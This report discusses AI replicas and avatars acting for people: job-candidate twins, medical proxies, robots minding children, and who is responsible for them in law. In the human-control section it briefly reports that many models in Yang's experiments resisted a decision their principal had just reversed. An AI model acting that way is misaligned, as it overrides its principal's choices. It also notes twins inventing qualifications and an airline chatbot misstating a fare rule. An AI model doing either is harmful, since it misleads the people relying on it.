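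Garg argues that recruiters spend much of a first interview checking facts, and that they could check these with the candidate's twin beforehand. The twin could also explain a career break that might otherwise count against the candidate. The recruiter would then have more time with the real person for questions that call for human judgement. Garg also imagines recruiters sending their own AI agents to question the twins, and suggests that they could then interview every candidate.

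A twin could help people whom recruiters would reject based on a résumé, but it could also harm them by making things up. An invented qualification, for example, could make an honest candidate look like a liar. Even if a twin answered only 1% of questions falsely, and its errors were independent, a 20-question interview would have about an 18% chance of including at least one false answer. If a recruiter's agent conducts the interview, there may be no human to notice that an answer sounds wrong.

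The twin would be safer if it answered only from the candidate's documents and declined any question they did not cover. Candidates should also get a transcript so they can correct mistakes before the recruiter decides. The candidate has to attend the later interview themselves, because the employer wants to know how they think and work with others, and the candidate needs to judge the employer.

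### Medical proxies

When a patient can no longer make decisions, a relative or other representative acts as their medical proxy. The proxy often has to make a *substituted judgement*, which means trying to choose what the patient would have chosen. Voinea and colleagues suggest that a replica of the patient could help by predicting which treatments the patient would prefer. Relatives might even talk to an avatar of the patient, which would give reasons for its preferences.

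There is a reasonable case for this. Relatives may never have discussed the subject with the patient, or may find it hard to separate the patient's wishes from their own. A replica could also draw on things the patient had written but never told the family. It could be useful without being extremely accurate. If relatives alone predicted 65% of a patient's choices correctly and a replica predicted 75%, the replica could improve their decisions.

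Replicas may not be that accurate, however. They predict opinions on familiar subjects fairly well, but interviews did not help Park and colleagues' simulations predict choices with real money at stake. Most people have never faced a decision like whether to stay on a ventilator, so their records contain few comparable choices. Serious illness may also change what they want, and by then they cannot correct the replica.

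The avatar's spoken reasons are the most doubtful part of the proposal. A language model can produce a plausible reason for either choice, and delivering it in the patient's voice adds no evidence about what the patient wanted. Hearing that voice could still strongly affect a grieving family. Relatives would learn more from a written prediction with the patient's own statements on the subject and an estimate of the prediction's reliability.

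Researchers could ask healthy people which treatments they would want in various situations, then compare how well replicas and relatives predict the answers. The test would be imperfect, because people may choose differently once they are ill. Even if replicas did better, relatives and doctors should decide on treatment. They should require stronger evidence before stopping a treatment than before continuing it for a few days, because death is irreversible. But they cannot wait indefinitely, because unwanted treatment also harms the patient.

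### What the public accepts

People in Dubai are much more willing to accept avatars in shops than in hospitals. *Public acceptance of cybernetic avatars in the service sector* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,001 residents between December 2024 and February 2025. Participants imagined an ideal future Dubai and said whether robot avatars would have a place in each of 20 settings there.

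| Setting | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Shopping malls | 74.5% |
| Airports | 69.6% |
| Universities | 49.7% |
| Government offices | 49.6% |
| Banks | 48.7% |
| Schools | 39.4% |
| Hospitals and clinics | 37.4% |
| Nursing homes | 32.3% |
| Dental clinics | 31.6% |

Acceptance also varied with the task. Most participants approved of avatars that give information (72.5%) or help people find a place (71.7%). About half (50.2%) approved of avatars for companionship and entertainment, and 43.2% approved of avatars that handle complaints, the lowest figure for any task.

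Aymerich-Franch and colleagues suggest that people are more reluctant to accept avatars that would deal with children, patients or older adults. The figures fit this explanation, but acceptance does not closely follow how much harm an avatar could do. Acceptance was lower for dental clinics than for hospitals, and 55.6% accepted security patrols, although guards have more power over people than staff who handle complaints.

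The survey had separate questions about settings and tasks, so a participant who rejected avatars in hospitals may have been imagining one that makes diagnoses, and might have accepted one that gives directions to the X-ray department. Participants could also answer "neutral", so those who did not agree were not necessarily opposed.

Everyone in the sample lived in Dubai and answered in English, and 85% had a positive view of robots. The researchers balanced the sample by gender and community rather than matching it to the city's population. The pictures they showed were of robots, not replicas of particular people, so the survey cannot show whether patients would accept an avatar of their own doctor. Like most visitors to Avatar Land, participants were judging an idea rather than a service they relied on. Public acceptance also cannot establish whether an avatar is safe, because people might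 welcome one that gives bad financial advice or reject one that would have helped them.

### Dividing the tasks

An avatar can reasonably act alone when its mistakes would be small and somebody could correct them. If the consequences would be more serious, a person should approve the act first, provided the avatar shows them enough to judge it. People should make decisions about someone's livelihood or health themselves, and should also handle tasks where the other person reasonably expects to deal with the principal. As replicas become more accurate, they may be able to do more without approval, but accuracy will not make them suitable for tasks that depend on the principal being present.

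| Role | The avatar can do alone | A person should approve | A person should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service worker | Give information and directions; pay small refunds | Large refunds; replies to serious complaints | Talk to customers who ask for a human |
| Manager | Approve routine leave and expenses within set limits | Changes to budgets or workloads | Hire, promote and dismiss; hold one-to-one meetings |
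| Teacher or adviser | Answer factual questions; run practice sessions | Marks and feedback that count towards a grade | Hold personal meetings; tell a student they are failing |
| Job candidate | Answer questions from the candidate's documents | Explanations that go beyond the documents | Attend the main interview; accept or refuse an offer |
| Medical proxy | Find what the patient said about treatment | Any prediction of the patient's wishes, before doctors rely on it | Decide on treatment, as the patient's representative with the doctors |

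## Avatars that look after children

A manager can hand some tasks to an avatar and keep others, because most of them can be done separately. Childcare is harder to divide, because a babysitter may have to play with a child, teach her a word, keep her away from the oven and wipe her nose within a few minutes. Each of these tasks needs different abilities. Talking and playing need little more than a voice and some ideas, while teaching also needs a sense of what the child already knows. Watching for danger needs constant attention, and physical care, such as lifting, feeding or comforting by touch, needs a strong and gentle body. An avatar that reads stories well could therefore be unable to help a child who is choking.

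It also matters whether a person chooses the avatar's words, as a grandmother does when she talks to a child through a robot. A parent's autonomous replica would choose its own, perhaps in the parent's voice. Researchers in Japan have tried several human-controlled avatars with children, always with other adults nearby.

### Greetings and health checks at a nursery

During the pandemic, Japanese nurseries had to keep out volunteers and visiting instructors. JST's *Human beings can be free from limitations of their bodies and space* describes a trial in which an older person greeted arriving children through Sota, a tabletop robot about 30 cm tall. An instructor also used the robot remotely to read picture books and play word games. The children accepted the robot, but JST acknowledges that the researchers could not compare it with the nursery's own staff.

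*Robot-Mediated Intergenerational Childcare* (Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues, 2024) is more positive about what seems to be the same greeting trial, in which five older adults each steered the robot for a day. It describes the robot's performance as comparable to the staff's. About 76% of the children stopped for the robot, while about 60% usually responded to a greeting from staff. But stopping to look at a new robot is different from answering a familiar teacher, so JST's caution seems justified.

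In their own, longer trial, Nakanishi and colleagues added a health check. On each of 20 days, a different person over 60 operated Sota from 8 to 9 a.m. The nursery had about 40 children, from babies to five-year-olds. The operator asked each arriving child to stand on a mark, read out their temperature from a thermal camera and asked a question, such as what they had eaten for breakfast. If a child had a fever, the operator told the staff. Software produced most of Sota's gestures so that the operator could concentrate on talking. A screen kept the children from touching the robot, and one staff member stood ready to step in.

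Video from 14 of the days shows 580 arrivals. The children stopped for the robot 398 times (69%), and the operators took 270 temperatures (47% of all arrivals). The nursery requires a temperature for every child, so staff would still have had to check more than half of them. Temperatures were often missed because a parent was carrying the child or was in a hurry. Sometimes a child stopped but the operator did not notice or did not speak to them, mostly when several children arrived together. The two people who classified these reasons often disagreed, so the exact share for each reason is unreliable. The operators' misses are still a warning for anyone who wants a remote operator to watch for danger, since these operators had one robot, one task and a shift of only an hour.

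Most children seemed to enjoy the robot. Their faces looked positive in 439 of 522 encounters and negative in 25, and the positive share rose during the trial. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that each new operator could continue the relationship that earlier ones had built, but the children may simply have got used to the robot. However, staff reported that a loud male voice startled some of the babies, and one parent said their child cried at the first meeting and avoided the robot afterwards.

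The operators enjoyed the work too, and rated children's character somewhat more favourably afterwards. The stress hormone cortisol fell by 29% on average in the 15 who gave blood. However, the researchers point out that these operators may have been nervous beforehand. Cortisol also normally falls during the morning.

The trial covered talking and one simple check. When the researchers discussed wider uses with the nursery, physical safety was the biggest concern, because carers hold small children's hands, spoon food into their mouths and rub their backs until they fall asleep. Sota did none of this, and the screen prevented even accidental contact.

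### Grandparents in the living room

In *ChiCaRo*, Abe, Shiomi and colleagues describe a robot that a toddler can play with directly. ChiCaRo is 35 cm tall, weighs 4 kg and moves on wheels. Its screen shows the operator's face, and it has a small hand that opens and shuts to take toys. The developers limited its speed to 30 cm a second, and it stops by itself when something is within 30 cm of its front or back.

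ChiCaRo's first test took place in a playroom with 17 parents and grandparents and 19 young children. The adults steered ChiCaRo and a smaller toy robot, Romo, for up to ten minutes each. They rated ChiCaRo's usefulness for remote play at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for Romo. The comparison was unfair to Romo because its video chat no longer worked, so the children could not see who was steering it. Four of the 19 children rejected ChiCaRo and eight rejected Romo, a difference that could be due to chance. Some children ran away or hid. One boy pointed at ChiCaRo while his mother was steering it and ordered it not to move.

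Three families then had ChiCaRo at home for five or six days, and four grandparents steered it from their own homes. The three grandchildren were about three years old on average. The families used it for 26 minutes a day, mainly to play games, chat and watch television together. The grandparents said they had longer conversations than on ordinary video calls because they could follow a child around the room. The mothers said it helped to have a grandparent watching the child while they cooked.

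This trial came closest to babysitting, but the mothers were at home. Abe and colleagues did not measure how quickly a grandparent noticed danger, or how much the mothers kept listening from the kitchen. The robot may have given the mothers a calmer half hour without making it safe for them to leave.

Watching through a robot also takes somebody's time. NEC's childcare robot PaPeRo can send pictures of a child to a parent's phone. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, point out that this is of little use to a busy parent, who would have to keep looking at the pictures. They therefore expected manufacturers to make the monitoring autonomous, so that the robot would call the parent only when something unusual happened. ChiCaRo relies on a grandparent's time instead, so it helps only when a grandparent is free. Its developers, who now call their aim "remote co-parenting",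 have also been working on AI that can interact with children autonomously, according to Meiji Gakuin University.

### Nine days in a primary-school class

Teaching is easier to test than babysitting because a teacher is already in the room. *Encouraging classroom activities for children using avatar robots* (Kawata, Maeda and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the robot Sota spent nine days in July 2022 in a class of 32 children aged 10 and 11. Two other classes, with 64 children in all, had no robot. Three university staff took turns operating Sota during lessons and breaks, and voice-changing software gave them all the same childlike voice. They kept a shared log of what Sota and the children had said so that each operator would know about earlier conversations.

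The robot was more like an encouraging classmate than a teacher. In lessons it spoke only when somebody called on it, then praised answers and asked children for their opinions. During breaks it chatted freely about lessons, friends and school life. The class teacher sent the operators photographs of the blackboard so they could follow the lesson.

The children rated how easy they found it to speak in class, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after the nine days.

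| Situation | Class with the robot | Classes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a clear answer | 5.8 → 6.2 | 5.9 → 5.6 |
| Questions without a clear answer | 4.7 → 4.7 | 4.2 → 4.1 |
| Speaking to a small group | 6.0 → 6.5 | 5.9 → 5.9 |
| Speaking to the whole class | 5.3 → 5.4 | 4.4 → 4.5 |

The gains are small, and only the one for clear answers would remain statistically significant after correcting for the four situations tested. Ratings of breaks also rose slightly in the class with the robot, but the difference from the other classes was not statistically significant. The class had already met the robot in an earlier trial, which may have made the children more comfortable with it. Kawata and colleagues did not test whether anyone learned more. Their results suggest that a friendly remote adult can make some children a little more willing to speak, at least when a teacher is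 running the lesson.

### From a remote relative to a parent's replica

A parent can learn little from these trials about leaving a child alone with an autonomous replica. People chose what the robot said, and a parent, teacher or nursery worker could deal with anything it could not. The good results may therefore depend on the adults a replica is supposed to replace.

A replica would also add the parent's own voice, which the trials lacked. Cloned voices can convince adults. In the experiments behind *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners took 58% of cloned voices for human, compared with 62% of real ones, according to Live Science's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. That result may not apply to a child at bedtime, who would be judging whether the voice was her mother's rather than whether it sounded human.

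There is little evidence on how young children respond to a parent's cloned voice, and much of what parents will read comes from sellers. StoryBee's *Voice Cloning*, a page promoting stories in a parent's cloned voice, claims without citing a study that children ask for "Daddy stories" more than "Daddy calls". It presents this as a benefit, but the preference could mean that a recording is replacing conversations with the father.

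Research on how infants respond to AI-generated videos has barely begun. *A novel approach to exploring infant gaze patterns with AI-manipulated videos* compares how children aged 12 to 14 months look at original and AI-altered videos. It is, by its own account, the first study of differences in infants' responses to real and AI-generated material. It aims to find out whether researchers can use altered videos instead of recordings of actors, so it does not test whether a replica can comfort a child.

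There is also little evidence on remote operators in family homes. ChiCaRo's home trial had only three families, and the operators were grandparents. Its developers expect children to be warier of strangers, so a company that hired people to mind children through robots could not assume that children would accept the operators as readily.

### An evening with a three-year-old

Suppose two parents go to a restaurant 20 minutes away and leave their three-year-old daughter with the mother's replica. The replica speaks in the mother's cloned voice through a robot with ChiCaRo's body, and it can telephone the mother. The robot's hand can open and close but cannot lift anything heavy. No adult is in the home.

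When something goes wrong, the software has to detect it and alert the mother. She has to answer, understand the situation and take control, which is the handover. Then somebody has to do something that helps. The child is safe only if:

**detection + alert + handover + action < time to harm**

The times in the table serve only to compare the four situations. All are assumptions except the duration of the fall, which is calculated from gravity. The ten minutes for distress is the longest the parents are willing to let her cry.

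| | Choking | Fall from a table | Request for a forbidden biscuit | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 4 minutes | 0.4 seconds | No serious harm | 10 minutes |
| Detection | 20 seconds | 1 second | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Alert | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Handover | 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Helpful action | 20 minutes to get home | 20 minutes to get home | 5 seconds to say no | 5 minutes to soothe her, or 20 to get home |
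| Total | 21 minutes | 21 minutes | 1 minute | 6 or 21 minutes |
| Setting limits | Can reduce the risk | Can reduce the risk | Works | Can ensure a call |
| Steering | Fails | Only before the fall | Works | May work |
| Correction | Too late | Too late for the injury | Works | Too late if she needs a parent there |

*Choking.* The mother is on the line after 75 seconds, with almost three minutes left, but neither she nor the robot can clear the child's airway. A neighbour with a key who was two minutes away would arrive after 3 minutes 15 seconds. Detection could easily take a minute longer, because a child whose airway is completely blocked cannot cry out, and the neighbour would then be too late. An adult in the next room could reach the child within 40 seconds of the start, even if they noticed nothing until the alarm.

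A professional operator who watched all evening would save time on detection and handover, but could not physically help the child. If the operator was watching several homes, the delay would return. The fan-out formula assumes that avatars can wait for the operator's attention, which is unsafe when a child is choking. The best protection is a limit set beforehand, such as no food unless an adult is in the room, with small toys put away, although a three-year-old may still find a coin under the sofa.

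A child falling from a table 75 cm high hits the floor in 0.4 seconds. A robot moving at 30 cm a second covers only 12 cm in that time, and no operator can react fast enough to steer it. In the nursery health checks, the operator's voice alone took about a second to reach the children. The operator has more time while the child is climbing up. If the climb takes ten seconds, an attentive operator might need three to notice, two to say "get down" and one for the delay, which leaves four for the child to obey. Software could be quicker if it recognised climbing reliably. After a fall, the replica can call for help, but it cannot check a bump on the head or pick the child up.

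*Forbidden food.* The replica handles this case best because refusing requires no physical action and a late answer does no harm. It can refuse outright, or ask the mother and refuse until she replies. However, a three-year-old may ask 20 times, and language models tend to be agreeable. If the replica had an independent 2% chance of giving in to each request, it would give in at least once on 33% of such evenings. A locked cupboard is a better limit because it stays shut however often the child asks. If the child has a serious allergy, the parents should keep the food out of the home rather than rely on the replica at all.

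The child might also take a biscuit without asking. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a robot taking doughnuts from a child to prevent obesity. They accept that it would be hard to object to a robot stopping a child from running into traffic, but they doubt that a robot's sensors and classifications are reliable enough to identify danger. A robot strong enough to restrain a child could also injure her. If she has only taken a biscuit, her parents would probably prefer that the robot let her eat it and tell them later.

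*Distress.* A replica can detect crying more easily than its cause. The Sharkeys point out that a child who has lost a toy needs a different response from one who has been abused. The child may also be crying because of the robot, as four of the 19 children in the playroom rejected ChiCaRo, and coming closer to comfort her would then make matters worse. The mother could take over and talk to the child on the screen. If that fails, she has to go home, which takes twice as long as the parents were willing to let the child cry. They could require the replica to call after two minutes of crying, whatever the suspected cause.

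Calming a child can also hide an illness. If she wakes with a fever and the replica soothes her back to sleep in her mother's voice, nobody may learn that she was ill until her parents return. The replica should therefore report that she woke, even if the problem appears to be resolved.

How far the parents are from home matters more than how well the replica imitates the mother. The Sharkeys describe a British couple sentenced to two years in prison for leaving their 16-month-old alone for up to three hours on about three occasions, though the child was not physically harmed. They think that with a robot monitoring the child, the time the parents needed to get home would probably be crucial. The computer scientist Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won’t Do Much Psychological Damage*, disagrees with them on much, but she also expects that someone responsible will always have to be near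 enough to handle emergencies. A robot might let that person do other things, or look after more children without becoming exhausted.

### Attachment and the carer's body

Even a child who came to no physical harm might miss something that only a human carer can give. The Sharkeys' main concern is *attachment*, the deep emotional bond between a small child and her usual carer. Children tend to form a secure attachment when a carer notices their signals and responds promptly and appropriately.

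A robot can respond promptly to a child. Toddlers at one day-care centre became more interested in a robot when they found that it giggled if they patted its head. But the right response to an upset child depends on why the child is upset. Someone who tries to play with a hungry baby responds without meeting the baby's need. The Sharkeys argue that a child who spent most of her time with such a carer would at best become insecurely attached, and might develop a serious attachment disorder.

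They infer this from research on human carers, because leaving children with robots for years to test it would be unethical. Their account of the technology is also old. In 2010, childcare robots recognised simple commands, while a current language model can discuss why a child might be upset and ask her about it. This weakens the claim that a machine cannot take context into account, at least with a child who can talk. The claim remains stronger for a baby, whose carer has to interpret cries and movements.

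The Sharkeys' argument is mainly about children raised almost exclusively by robots. They think occasional use may do a securely attached child no more harm than a few hours of television, but they want more research. They are less worried about a robot that a parent controls, for example to talk to and hug a child in hospital quarantine.

Evers and Farisco, in *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children's Brain Development*, are less reassured by a parent's ability to steer the robot. They list what an infant's brain needs to develop well, including touch, smell, eye contact, facial expressions and emotional responses. A robot can sing a lullaby or imitate a smile, but current robots have no warm skin, heartbeat or human smell. They argue that if a child needs to be held, a parent present only through a robot is ethically much the same as an absent one.

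This objection applies to a perfect replica as much as to a poor one, because a replica that copies the mother's judgement still lacks her body. Its strength depends on the child's age and how long the parent is away. Much of the evidence for lasting brain damage comes from severe deprivation, including experiments that deprived newborn animals of sight in one eye, so it is a poor guide to the effects of one evening in a loving family. Evers and Farisco therefore judge a childcare robot by the type of care, the context and the extent of its use. They see little harm in a robot that sings to a child or helps keep the house safe, but they become more concerned as it replaces more of the human care.

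They also worry about children who spend most of their time with robots. Children learn to cope with emotions partly by living with human carers, who get tired, lose their temper and make up afterwards. A child used to a more even-tempered robot might find people frightening and withdraw. Bryson similarly suggests that some children may come to prefer machines because machines are more predictable. She adds that this might not be bad for them, since a machine could also give a child stability and comfort.

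### Relief for parents and poor alternatives

A robot's shortcomings matter less if the alternative is worse. Evers and Farisco warn against comparing robots with an idealised family. Exhausted parents fake cheerfulness too, and some carers are violent. A neutral robot would arguably be better for a child than a violent carer. Robots could also give women, who do most of the world's childcare, more time for work or education. This would matter most where nurseries are scarce. In Italy, about a third of children under three attend one, and places are much scarcer in the south than in the north. In Sweden, 86% of children aged one to five are enrolled in nurseries, so parents there have less need for a robot.

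Evers and Farisco also see that the argument could backfire, because a government might close good nurseries to save money if robots cost less. The Sharkeys object similarly to the claim that a robot is better than nothing. They concede that it may be true in extreme cases, such as the Romanian orphanages where children had almost no contact with adults. The psychologist Harry Harlow found that baby monkeys raised alone clung to a cloth-covered dummy and were braver when it was nearby, but they still grew up with severely disturbed behaviour. A robot may be better than a dummy, but the Sharkeys fear that institutions short of money would use robots when they need more staff.

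The journal Interaction Studies (2010) published the Sharkeys' article with a set of replies. In *Strange carers*, Petters, Waters and Schonbrot (2010) thought that children with part-time robot carers would still bond mainly with people, and that the quality of human care would probably determine the children's development. They saw considerable potential for robots to extend what parents do. Bryson predicted that companies would market robots as toys or monitors to avoid liability, and that most parents would treat them much like television.

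In their response, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) explained that they had chosen the extreme case deliberately, as engineers test a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. They also accepted that robots might become carers by stealth. A company could sell a robot as a toy and leave parents to discover that it keeps a child occupied. Another commentator, Whitby, described parents who start with strict limits and relax them under pressure from long working hours.

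This possibility makes Bryson's prediction less reassuring. A label that reads "for entertainment only" protects the company, but it does not help a tired parent who has left the child with the robot for ten minutes without trouble and is considering half an hour. ChiCaRo avoids some of this risk because every session takes up a grandparent's time. An autonomous replica has no such limit, so parents would have to set one, preferably before they first use it.

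Zoll and Spielhagen wanted a stricter test, in which a robot's makers would have to show that it benefits children, not only that it does no harm. They thought that even part-time care by a robot might affect a child's attachments. Whether a robot benefits a child will depend on what it replaces. A grandparent on a screen while the mother cooks is company the child would not otherwise have, but a replica that replaces a babysitter removes the only adult in the home.

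### What a small child can understand

Danaher and Nyholm's principle for using duplicates requires third parties to know they are dealing with one, but a three-year-old may not understand what a duplicate is. ChiCaRo's screen showed children the face of the person steering it. In the nursery health checks and the school class, however, the researchers did not tell children that a person was steering Sota. The nursery children heard beforehand that an autonomous robot was coming, and the operators pretended to be that robot. Their parents received information about the trial and consented. The researchers had a practical reason for not telling the children, since people may be more willing to talk to a robot than to a stranger.

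Withholding the truth from the school class is harder to justify, because most ten-year-olds can understand that somebody is speaking through a robot. The operators asked the children about their friendships and logged conversations for one another, so a child who told Sota about a quarrel at break was telling an adult, who might write it down for two other adults. The Sharkeys warn that children may tell a robot things in confidence because they think of it as a friend.

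Explaining how a robot works may not change how a child feels about it. Sherry Turkle and colleagues introduced 60 children aged 5 to 13 to two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When one of the robots failed to speak, children decided that it was shy, ill or asleep. They still saw the robots as possible friends even after the researchers showed them how the machines worked.

The Sharkeys think some illusions are harmless, as when parents let a toddler believe in a puppet. They think an illusion becomes a harmful deceit when it lures a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overestimate what the robot can do. A replica in the mother's voice could easily do both. The child might think her mother was listening, and the mother might feel that she had left part of herself at home.

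Small children can sometimes use a simple, concrete explanation. After the playroom test, a mother told her son that she had been controlling Romo, and he asked her to control it some more and play with him. StoryBee quotes a six-year-old who said that the voice in her stories was both the robot and her dad. These are only anecdotes, and the second comes from a company with a product to sell. The boy's mother had also been controlling the robot herself, which is easier to explain than a voice that is Mummy's when Mummy doesn't know what it is saying.

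For a child this young, transparency could mean knowing what she can expect from the avatar, even if she cannot understand how it works. Parents could check by asking, "Can Mummy hear you now?" and "Who can pick you up if you fall?" A child who gets these wrong might tell the replica that her tummy hurts and then wait for her mother to come. Giving the replica its own voice, and showing the mother's face only when she is on the call herself, would make the right answers easier to learn. A baby cannot answer these questions, so the adults have to make sure that someone who can pick her up is there.

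## Who is responsible for what an avatar does

If a child gets hurt while her mother's robot replica is minding her, nobody will punish the robot, but people will ask whether the parents, the developer or somebody else should be held responsible. Some philosophers think a machine can be so autonomous that no human should be held responsible for what it does, which leaves a *responsibility gap*.

### The responsibility gap

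The argument runs as follows:

1. An autonomous system does harm for which people would normally hold somebody responsible.
2. The system cannot be responsible, because it is not the kind of thing that can answer for its acts.
3. Its makers, owners and users are not responsible either, because they did not choose the act and could not have foreseen or prevented it.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

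Most of the disagreement is about the third step. That step seems easier to reject for a replica, because a replica copies an identifiable person, who usually decided to use it. Allaire, for example, does not write his bot's answers, but he did make the bot available to his staff.

Danaher and Nyholm agree that this link might help to close the gap, but they point out that relying on it means assuming the person copied is responsible for creating and using the duplicate, which may be false. A colleague made the cowboy video of Wasabi's head of sales, and Marjorie apparently had no say in the version of CarynAI that Forever Voices kept running. A familiar voice shows whom a replica copies but not who deployed it, so it makes more sense to start with whoever decided to use the replica, whether or not that was the person copied.

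A person can be responsible for what their avatar does without having been able to predict the exact act. Somebody who gives an avatar a bank card knows that it might buy the wrong thing, even if they can't guess what.

A company could owe a customer money for something that no individual deserves blame for. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) note that some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. Having no one to blame is a more serious problem for punishment than for compensation, because legislators can decide in advance who pays.

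### Blame without credit

A principal may get the blame for a replica's failures but no credit for its successes. Danaher and Nyholm take this *credit–blame asymmetry* from work by Porsdam Mann and colleagues on generative AI. If a best man's replica writes an insulting wedding speech, the guests will blame him for using it carelessly. If the speech is brilliant, they may feel he did too little to deserve praise.

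This may be fair, because people can be blamed for carelessness merely for failing to take reasonable care, but they need effort or skill to earn credit. The best man could earn some credit by rewriting the speech or by spending months teaching the replica his sense of humour.

The asymmetry gives a principal who wants the credit a reason to hide the replica's part in the work, even though the people who receive the work may have good reason to know about it. It also makes delegation a poor way to escape blame, though escaping blame is one of the reasons people delegate decisions.

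### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design systems so that the gap does not arise. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control but could not say exactly what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their definition on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

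A person can be "in the loop" without having meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process, but may lack the information or the options to change the result. The same is true of a user who taps "Allow" without reading the request. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions that they consider necessary for meaningful control of any autonomous system.

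The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have acted differently if they had been different. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so the classifier had learned to detect snow and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

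An avatar can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it declines all work calls after 6 p.m. because its principal does, and she does so to eat with her children. If the avatar has learned only the time, it will match her decisions perfectly in an ordinary month, but it will also decline calls when the children are away at camp and she would be glad to work. A high rate of agreement with past decisions therefore does not prove tracking. A better test is to change the reason and check whether the avatar's behaviour changes too. Many of the models in Yang's experiments failed a test like this when they resisted a decision that the principal had just reversed.

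The condition does not specify whose reasons count. They could be the user's, the designers' or even legislators', and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. CarynAI may have responded more to its developer's interest in paying customers than to Marjorie's wishes. Anyone assessing whether an avatar is under control should therefore also identify who controls it.

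The *tracing* condition requires that people can trace the outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and use who properly understood the system and their responsibility for it. That person need not have been in control when the harm happened. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink and drive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, whose aircraft can swerve automatically to avoid a collision. Before a flight, a pilot should check that the system will let him do what he ought to do. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors, so responsibility can pass to them if they did their work badly. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. By this standard, a principal should find out what an avatar can access before switching it on, and a developer who makes that hard to discover is partly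 responsible.

The robot replica minding a three-year-old fails the tracking condition if the child chokes, because it cannot act on her need for help even if it recognises the danger. The tracing condition can still hold. If the parents knew the replica could not help and left anyway, responsibility traces back to that decision, much as it does for the drunk driver.

The tracking condition can also be met when the tracing condition isn't. For example, an agent might pay a woman's bills exactly as she wants for years, and keep doing so after she develops dementia. It still tracks her reasons, but she no longer understands it. Unless a relative has taken over or the developer's understanding is enough, nobody meets the tracing condition, and people may not notice this until the agent makes a mistake.

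The account is more useful for finding such weaknesses than for certifying that an avatar is safe. Engineers still have to choose a "reasonable threshold" for reliability, and people who agree on both conditions can disagree about which reasons are relevant.

### An avatar's legal status

Courts cannot order an avatar to pay, because the law treats it as a thing. The legal scholar Fumio Shimpo explains, in his part of the chapter by Nakano and colleagues, that the law recognises only human beings and legal entities, such as companies, as persons. An avatar is neither, so a robot is classed as a tangible object and an on-screen avatar as an intangible one.

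With Ian Kerr, Shimpo set out three ways to treat contracts made by software as early as 2000:

- *Legal personality.* The software becomes a legal person, as a company is, and makes the contract itself.
- *An extension of the user.* The law treats the software's acts as those of the person who uses it, even if that person knew nothing about them.
- *The Roman model.* Slaves in ancient Rome had no legal personality, but some ran businesses and made contracts for their masters. Software could likewise act as an intermediary without becoming a person.

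Another legal scholar, Ugo Pagallo, thinks it makes no sense to give robots legal personality so that they can make contracts in their own right. He finds the Roman comparison more helpful, partly because it suggests that a robot might have its own assets. This could protect a principal from ruin, but at other people's expense. If an avatar with a $5,000 fund caused a $50,000 loss and its principal owed nothing more, the victim would bear the other $45,000.

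American law mostly treats software as an extension of its user. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal law on electronic signatures also protects such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. This condition doesn't settle the hardest case, in which an avatar does something that the person it represents had forbidden.

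Sales avatars and shopping agents already take part in transactions. Shimpo nevertheless thinks companies are unlikely to use avatars for legal acts, but his example is a mascot, Chiba Prefecture's Chiba-kun, which nobody expects to sign documents for the governor. *Exploring the ethical, legal, and social implications of cybernetic avatars* (Shineha, 2025) lists accountability and regulatory gaps among the problems that cybernetic avatars are likely to share with related technologies.

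### When software speaks for its principal

Under agency law, a company is normally bound by a promise that it authorised an employee to make. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, it can also be bound by an unauthorised promise if its own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the employee had permission. Software is not a person, so it does not fit the traditional idea of an agent, but a court can reach much the same result by treating the software's messages as the company's own.

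Under negligence law, liability depends on whether the principal took reasonable care. An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to the airline's chatbot, customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

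Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so Air Canada owed the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

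Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which had dealt mainly with pre-programmed tools. The decision carries limited weight elsewhere because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline did not explain how the chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on.

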